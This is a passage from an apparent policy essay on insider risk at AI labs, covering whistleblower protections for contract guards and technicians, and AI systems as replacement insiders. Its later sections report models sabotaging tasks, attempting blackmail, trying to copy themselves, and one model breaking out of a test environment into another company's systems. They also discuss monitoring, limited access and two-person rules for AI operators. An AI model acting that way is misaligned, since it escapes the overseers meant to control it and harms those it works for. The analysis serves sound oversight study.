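A guard or technician employed by another firm is in a slightly better position than a self-employed contractor, because California's general labour law bars employers from punishing staff who report a violation of the law to the authorities. FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* shows that SB 53 leaves this right in place. The guard therefore seems to be protected from retaliation by the security company, but it is less clear what would stop the lab from asking that company to send a different guard.

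Self-employed contractors might still persuade a court to help them. LawAI thinks that those who work full-time for one company on long contracts could argue that they are really employees, and Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* says a good lawyer could make a case for some contractors. But few people would want to risk their livelihood on such an argument. California's law also covers only people with Californian employment contracts, so it probably doesn't protect technicians at the campus in Abilene, Texas.

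A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would fill many of these gaps. It covers independent contractors and defines an employer broadly enough to include contractors and subcontractors, so it appears to cover a security company's guards. It protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, with no minimum number of deaths, and reports of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI. Guards and technicians are well placed to notice lapses such as a door that never locks.

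However, the bill's protection for operators is limited. It covers reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people at the worker's own employer, but doesn't list the press. A contract guard would therefore have protection for telling a member of Congress, but might have no clear protection for warning the lab's safety team.

The bill does not appear to have become law. Sayidali and colleagues report that its supporters proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026. The National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for the original bill in mid-October.

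| Law | Status in late 2026 | Self-employed contractors | Employees of a guard or maintenance firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and general labour law | In force | No, unless a court treats them as employees | Apparently yes, against their own employer, for reporting a violation |
| New York's general whistleblower law | In force | Yes | Yes, but less clearly if the danger comes from a client |
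| Federal law on defence contractors | In force | Limited | Yes, if their firm works on a defence contract |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed | Yes | Apparently yes |

New York's law also protects people who report serious dangers, even when no law has been broken. The whistleblower law for defence contractors matters because several AI labs now work for the Pentagon. The *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025* would extend that law's protection from employees to a wider group of "protected individuals". The House of Representatives debated a 2026 version on 30 November but postponed the vote, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026).

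### Replacing operators with machines

A lab could reduce the risk of disloyal operators by replacing some of them with machines. A robot guard has no debts or grudges, and no children for a gang to threaten. But it also has no conscience unless somebody builds in an equivalent, so the lab would lose people who could refuse a criminal order.

People still do most of the building, repairs and guarding at AI sites, although software runs much of the cooling and monitoring in modern data centres and a few sites use robots for patrols. Martin and Mercer noted in October 2025 that most AI systems had little ability to act directly on physical objects, but they thought the gap with humans was shrinking rapidly.

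Cost may not prevent automation for long. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. The unarmed guard's job in Atlanta paid $19.50. The comparison is too favourable to the robot, which can't yet do everything a guard does, but a lab that could run a capable one for $1 an hour would be strongly tempted to replace its guards.

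The AI system would then become an insider, with authorised access of its own. Martin and Mercer propose adapting the methods employers use for people. A lab would test a system before trusting it, limit its access, and monitor it afterwards in case new data or an outsider's instructions changed its behaviour. Systems from different suppliers could check each other's work, much as colleagues notice when someone behaves oddly.

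Pistillo and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, make similar proposals for the US government. They want agencies to test models under realistic conditions, monitor them continuously and decide in advance what behaviour would lead them to withdraw a model's access. In experiments, models have sabotaged tasks, attempted blackmail and tried to copy themselves elsewhere. Pistillo and colleagues accept that these results don't show how models will behave in ordinary use. But by August 2026 an OpenAI model had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face, as Sayidali and colleagues describe.

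Some of the main protections against human insiders work differently on AI insiders, so Pistillo and colleagues go too far when they call the two risks "functionally indistinguishable". The fear of losing a job or going to prison can deter a guard, but an AI system has no salary to lose and nobody can imprison it, so such threats may have very little effect on it. But a lab can run thousands of tests on a model before giving it any access, which it could never do with a guard.

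The two-person rule also offers less protection when both operators are copies of the same model, because the copies don't act independently. If there is a 1% chance that the model has a secret loyalty, there is still about a 1% chance that both copies have it. A lab would need models with separate origins, or a person as one of the two operators.

Researchers also disagree about whether an AI insider should ever report its employer. Pistillo and colleagues list whistleblowing by AI models among the insider risks, because a model might pass secrets to someone with no right to them. Davidson and colleagues want AI systems to alert independent parties when somebody asks for help with a coup. The two positions are compatible if several parties agree beforehand on what a model may report and to whom. The model would then have a lawful channel for alerting an agreed oversight body, but it would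 still be leaking if it emailed a journalist on its own initiative.

Davidson and colleagues also want AI systems to refuse some orders, even when a military leader insists that the orders are legal. This could preserve part of the protection that human refusal gives now. But a model often has less information than a soldier about its situation and is easier to deceive, so a leader might trick it into helping. The leader might also control its training and remove its ability to refuse. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that labs publish the rules for their models, let outsiders test whether the models follow them, and design security that even senior executives can't bypass.

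A lab could also keep people in the few posts where refusal matters most, such as approving any move of the weights, and leave the patrols to machines. It would still have to protect itself against the custodians in those posts, but a chief executive who wanted to misuse the weights would have to persuade them first.
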